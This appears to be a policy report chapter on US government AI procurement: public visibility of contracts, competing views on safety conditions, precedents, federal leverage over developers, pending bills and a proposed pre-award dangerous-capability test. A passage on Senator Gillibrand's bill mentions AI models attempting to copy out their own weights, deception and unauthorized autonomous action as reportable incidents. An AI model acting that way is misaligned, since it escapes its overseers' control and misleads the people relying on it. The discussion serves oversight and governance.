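Although the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance, the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Establishing that benchmark through litigation could take years. A contracting officer could get the same result sooner by including five or six of the practices in the next solicitation.

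### What outsiders can check

| Public source | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending records | Amounts committed, extensions and formal terminations | A temporary suspension of use, and the reason for it |
| Published clauses and templates | The standard duties | What the parties changed in the signed version |
| Agencies' AI inventories | Which uses an agency reports | Military and intelligence uses, and most contract terms |
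| The government's list of excluded companies | Suspensions and debarments | Informal decisions not to buy |
| Reports by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office | Whether an agency followed its own rules | Agencies that nobody has audited |

The quickest remedies are often hard for the public to see. A debarment appears on a public list, but an agency can switch off a model and restore it a few days later without creating any record that a journalist would find. Suppliers' notices about weakened guardrails go to contracting officers, and GSA's clause apparently doesn't require anyone to publish them. An outsider can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though the supplier will probably argue that they contain trade secrets.

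Defense agreements are harder for outsiders to monitor. Spending databases show how much the Pentagon has committed under its prototype deals, but published clauses don't reliably show what other transaction agreements contain. For classified work, outsiders must rely on congressional committees and inspectors general, who can read the agreements but may not be able to describe them publicly.

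## Deciding whether public support should carry safety conditions

Officials can enforce only the conditions they have written, and few of those concern a model's dangerous capabilities. People disagree about whether the government should add more conditions of this kind and whether purchasing officials should write them.

### Four answers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to use its purchasing power. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* welcomes a law that will bring AI security standards into Pentagon contracts, because such requirements "create market incentives for vendors to prioritize security-by-design principles". (The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the annual defense policy law.) Securing a model for one large customer usually completes most of the work needed to secure it for others. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026)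 similarly says that terms set by the Pentagon, the government's biggest technology buyer, "can become de facto rules" outside the military.

Hegseth favors buying quickly. In his January 2026 memorandum, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). Vice President Vance told a conference in Paris in 2025 that the future of AI would be won "by building", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the best American ones, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that too much bureaucracy could cost the United States its lead, according to a Greek account of CNBC's reporting, Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του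 την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

A month's delay obviously hurts an analyst who needs the tool, while nobody can say in advance what a test would catch. But Hegseth's comparison holds only if safety work takes long enough to matter, which depends on how officials arrange it.

The Association for Competitive Technology wants lighter terms for a different reason. It complained that GSA's June draft did not require the government to disclose how it had tested a model's neutrality until it was terminating the contract, and gave suppliers no fixed period to correct a fault. Companies would raise their prices to cover that risk, and small ones, which often lack the lawyers to interpret a vague clause, would be less willing to compete. A secret safety test would create the same problem.

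Others think the decision belongs to Congress. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes an article by Daniel Castro, who thought the dispute raised the question of whether officials, vendors or legislators should set the limits on military AI. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) called regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". The University of Oxford's *Pentagon Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) describes large gaps in existing law, on matters such as domestic surveillance with AI, that procurement can't fill. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden and now also advises Anthropic, jointly called on Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims.

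A statute lasts longer than a contract, which is mostly an advantage, but Congress would have to write it so that agencies could still change suppliers. An article in Lawfare argues that a future administration should be free to stop using Grok, which the current administration has deployed on classified networks and at a DOE laboratory.

Public supercomputers raise a separate question because time given to companies is unavailable to universities. The government could reserve these machines for public-interest research. Asad Ramzanali came close to this view when he objected to cuts in other science while the Genesis Mission grew, but he didn't ask the government to exclude companies.

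These views overlap more than they appear to in public debate. Congress could satisfy both ARI and Castro by passing a law about what agencies may buy, and could still keep the terms short enough for a small supplier to follow.

### How a voluntary program becomes a requirement

Tillipman describes three ways in which a voluntary program, such as the testing under Executive Order 14409, could become a condition of selling to the government. Congress can write the requirement into a statute. The President can order it, and OMB and the agencies then turn the order into memoranda, regulations and clauses. An agency can also put it in a single solicitation, even if no statute, regulation or government-wide clause requires it. Outsiders might never notice a requirement set this last way, though they could easily find one in a statute.

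The executive branch can set conditions quickly. OMB issued its memorandum on neutral models five months after Trump's order, and a president could presumably require tests for dangerous capabilities just as fast. Conditions can also cover subcontractors at every tier, as DOE's 2026 clause does.

An agency that wants suppliers to take part in testing can require it or award points for it when scoring proposals. A company that hasn't taken part can't win if testing is required, but it can still compete at a disadvantage if testing only earns points. Suppose an agency scores proposals out of 100 and reserves five points for companies whose models have been through government testing. Company A earns 88 points without testing. Company B earns 85 on everything else, plus the five for testing, and wins with 90. Tillipman thinks that a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because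 companies change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate, and that it can later become a requirement.

A scoring advantage for safety works only where companies compete for the same award, and most civilian agencies don't buy frontier models that way. GSA accepted OneGov offers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI without choosing among them, so five extra points would have changed nothing. Only a minimum safety requirement would have much effect on those deals. DOE could use scoring when it chooses research teams or developers for federal land, because those applicants compete with one another.

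### Three earlier rules

Tillipman supports her argument with three precedents. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. FedRAMP started as OMB guidance on approving cloud services and became a practical requirement for selling them. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) makes defense contractors show that they protect certain unclassified information.

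| Rule | How long it took | Cost to a small supplier | Effect beyond government sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | About three years, from a stronger statute in 1998 to enforceable standards in 2001 | Design work, but no certification fee, because vendors document their own products | Other large buyers began asking for the same documents |
| FedRAMP | Eleven years, from OMB's policy in 2011 to a statute in 2022 | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars for assessment and upkeep | Unclear, because many vendors run a separate government version |
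| CMMC | Fifteen years, from an executive order on sensitive information in 2010 to a phased start in contracts in 2025 | About $105,000 over three years for an outside assessment at the middle level, by the Pentagon's 2024 estimate | Mostly within the defense supply chain |

The Pentagon's estimate excludes the cost of the security work itself, on the reasoning that contractors were already required to do it. The assessment alone would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue almost 2 percent of that revenue each year. According to Tillipman, industry also narrowed CMMC and slowed it for years. A condition that companies dislike may therefore arrive late and in a weaker form.

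Section 508's accessibility requirements are the best evidence that a federal purchasing rule can change the products sold to other buyers. Tillipman explains that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. She doesn't measure the effect, though, and other disability laws also pushed companies toward accessibility, so the change wasn't due to federal purchasing alone.

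Under FedRAMP, a company that can afford a separate product line can put its government customers on special servers and leave its other customers on the existing ones. Security rules for frontier models could easily have the same result, since Anthropic has already sold the Pentagon a separate version of Claude.

A test for dangerous capabilities would probably work more like Section 508. A model's knowledge of pathogens is mostly in its weights, and the government and commercial versions usually share most of their training, so if an evaluator finds a problem in the underlying model, the developer learns something about both versions. But safeguards are easier to separate. A developer could make the model refuse more requests from federal users without changing anything for the public.

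### How much leverage the government has

Measured by revenue, the government has very little leverage over the largest developers. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI now runs for two years, so its $200 million ceiling averages $100 million a year, or about 0.14 percent of that revenue.

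| Federal business with OpenAI | Amount | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ceiling, all in one year | $200 million | 0.29% |
| Pentagon ceiling, spread over two years | $100 million a year | 0.14% |
| One million civilian users, each paying for $5 of usage a month | $60 million a year | 0.09% |
| Pentagon obligations by March 2026 | $2 million | 0.003% |

The user figure is illustrative and based on usage in the earlier example of a 50,000-person agency. Even if real usage were ten times higher, federal users would provide less than 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

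A developer might want several things from the government besides revenue. One is prestige, since a bank choosing a model may be reassured that the Pentagon uses it on classified networks. Tillipman expects government testing to become a similar credential, which developers could show to buyers even if no solicitation required the testing.

Classified data is probably worth less to developers than it sounds. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and GSA's clause generally bars training on civilian agencies' data. A company can more easily gain security-cleared staff and experience of how demanding users work.

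The government's largest source of leverage is the effect that excluding a developer has on the developer's other customers. When Hegseth announced in February that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, he threatened far more revenue than the Pentagon's contract was worth. Other developers saw this, and Tillipman thinks it helps explain why companies welcomed the June order so quickly. But Hegseth had no legal authority for the broad boycott, and the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers only Pentagon work. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, while that exclusion was in force. Officials who want to stay within the law should therefore expect less leverage than the February announcement seemed to give them.

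A small supplier may have to accept a condition, whatever compliance costs, that OpenAI could refuse without much financial harm. If a 200-person company earns half its revenue from the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, losing that customer could close it. Officials can therefore easily end up with the most power over the companies that know least about the model.

Free supercomputer time gives the government even less leverage over frontier developers. The largest INCITE award, 2 million node-hours, would supply less than 1 percent of the estimated computation behind Grok 4, and xAI wouldn't accept a burdensome safety rule in exchange. But an award one-tenth that size supported Crivelli's work on clinical language models, so supercomputer time can matter a great deal to a university. This is a good reason to favor public-interest research on these machines. Banning companies would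 go too far, because it would also exclude a small firm that wants to publish its work on alloys. DOE could get most of the benefit of a ban by strictly enforcing its publication rules.

Developers might accept serious conditions for access to larger public machines. The administration's 2027 budget request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At the cost per chip implied by the Paducah plan, that could buy enough chips to do, in about three weeks, as much computing as Grok 4's training required. But the request was for defense money, so the military may want the machines for itself. The administration also planned to get the money through budget reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority avoid a filibuster, and Republicans are about to lose that majority.

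### What Congress has passed and proposed

Several AI provisions of the 2026 defense act are already law, and Congress was close to finishing the 2027 version in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defense act, section 1513 | AI security standards for Pentagon contractors | Law, with a progress report due in June 2026 |
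| 2026 defense act, section 1533 | A common framework for assessing the Pentagon's models | Law, with the framework due in June 2027 and assessments by January 2028 |
| 2026 defense act, section 6602 | Safety tracking and model contract terms for intelligence agencies | Law |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, S. 4656 | A reporting clause for suppliers of frontier models | Introduced June 2, 2026, and referred to committee |
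| 2027 defense bill | AI incident reporting and competition in AI buying, among other provisions in the House and Senate versions | Final text expected within days |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal rules for the largest developers, with limits on state rules | Introduced July 23, 2026, and under revision |

Section 1513, which ARI praised, began with bipartisan support. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill, which included a security framework for AI, by 26 votes to 1, according to Mondaq's *AI implications in Senate and House committees versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The Pentagon must amend its acquisition rules, or take similar action, to apply the standards to contractors. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Given Hegseth's memorandum, Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, and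 they urge Congress to check that it weighs the two properly.

They also find two weaknesses in section 1533. Developers release new models many times a year, but the first assessments aren't due until two years after the law passed. The Pentagon also has to assess only systems with at least 500 users a year, although some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer.

Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI they buy for safety, among other qualities, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. However, the model contract terms cover data rights, dependence on proprietary information and competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). An agency could therefore find a safety problem and have no contract term that addresses it.

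Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to a full model-safety condition. It would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in every agreement for a frontier model, and to add it to existing agreements within 90 days of enactment. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, including an attempt by the model to copy them out. They would have seven days to report worrying behavior they hadn't already disclosed, such as deception, unauthorized autonomous action or new capabilities related to biological weapons.

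The duty in Gillibrand's clause covers models that the company develops or trains, so it would reach the training incidents that GSA's clause misses. But it starts when the company discovers something, and a company that never looks for a dangerous capability is less likely to find one. The clause would work much better if the company also had to test for such capabilities. Gillibrand's bill would also restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to track people in the United States, which would address much of Anthropic's concern about surveillance without relying on a contract.

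The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would not restrict state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state could still refuse to buy an untested model, even if it couldn't regulate the developer directly. None of the measures in the table appears to stop federal agencies from setting their own safety conditions.

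The defense bill is the most likely of the pending measures to pass. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill has passed every year for half a century. However, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that disputes over spending and Iran made its passage unusually uncertain this year.

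The other bills lapse when the new Congress takes office in January, unless leaders attach them to a bill that passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 votes in the Senate. Democrats have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracting but haven't decided who will lead on AI.

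### A dangerous-capability test before award

Suppose an official wants to add this condition to a solicitation:

*The developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must show, before award, that an approved evaluator has tested the version on offer for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, with its safeguards on and off.*

The condition requires a test and a report but sets no maximum score. The official should read the results and record why the safeguards are adequate for the planned use.

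An agency has the legal authority to decide what it needs to buy, and the licensing disclaimer in the June order doesn't take that away. But agencies may restrict competition only as far as their needs justify, and a losing bidder could protest that a chatbot for drafting letters doesn't need a biological weapons test. The official should write down the reason for the condition in advance. One reason is continuity of service, because an agency has an interest in knowing about dangers that might lead to a shutdown like that of Anthropic's two models in June. GSA could avoid repeated arguments by issuing a class deviation, and Congress could settle the matter by statute. For supercomputer time, DOE can simply put the condition in its call for proposals.

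The Commerce Department's center is the obvious choice of tester because it already does this work, but its unsettled leadership and informal ties to the White House leave its independence in doubt. A developer could now lose a contract over a bad result, so it should see its results and be able to get a second test from an outside laboratory. The government would first have to accredit some laboratories, as Tillipman proposes.

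At the center's budget and pace, one evaluation costs a little over $400,000. If six developers each released four covered models a year, testing them all would cost about $10 million, so Congress would have to double the center's budget or let developers pay. Agencies should share results, because if 40 agencies each ordered their own test of the same model, they would spend $16 million in total.

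The test need not add much time either. A 30-day test would cause no delay if it ran during the longer wait for approval on the military's classified networks. When the model is updated later, the agency can keep using the tested version until the new one has gone through the same process, though its staff may be a few weeks behind commercial customers.

To limit the effect on small suppliers, a testing condition should place the duty on the company that trained the model. A reseller would only have to name the version it is selling and attach the developer's evidence. Most small companies' own models would fall below the computing threshold. For open-weight models, the government can download the weights and run the test itself, so it doesn't need a promise from a developer with no federal contract. The Association for Competitive Technology noted that GSA's June draft could have treated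 outside security researchers as "developers" just for testing a model. The condition should expressly exclude these researchers, because it depends on their work and would otherwise drive them away.

The whole government should use one standard. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in a debate about state laws that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Twenty agencies with 20 different tests would create the same problem. Officials should publish the tests' subjects and general method in advance but keep the questions secret.

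To show that a model meets the safety conditions, the evaluator should send the agency a short statement with the exact model version, the test date, the subjects the tests covered, the state of the safeguards and the main results. The developer should certify that it delivered the same version the evaluator tested. An agency that uses the model through an online service can't inspect the weights, so it should rerun a fixed set of questions after delivery and look for unexplained changes. The solicitation should say that the certification is material to payment, as OMB already does for neutrality.

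A company whose model hasn't been tested is ineligible for an award until it gets a test. The official should announce the start date several months ahead so that a backlog at the center doesn't exclude a developer. If the developer replaces the model after award without a new test, the agency should return to the tested version or suspend use, and give the developer 30 days to arrange the test. The agency should terminate for cause only if the developer refuses or misses that deadline. A developer that knowingly certifies the wrong version should face liability under the False Claims Act and possible debarment, because the agency would have relied on a test of a different model.
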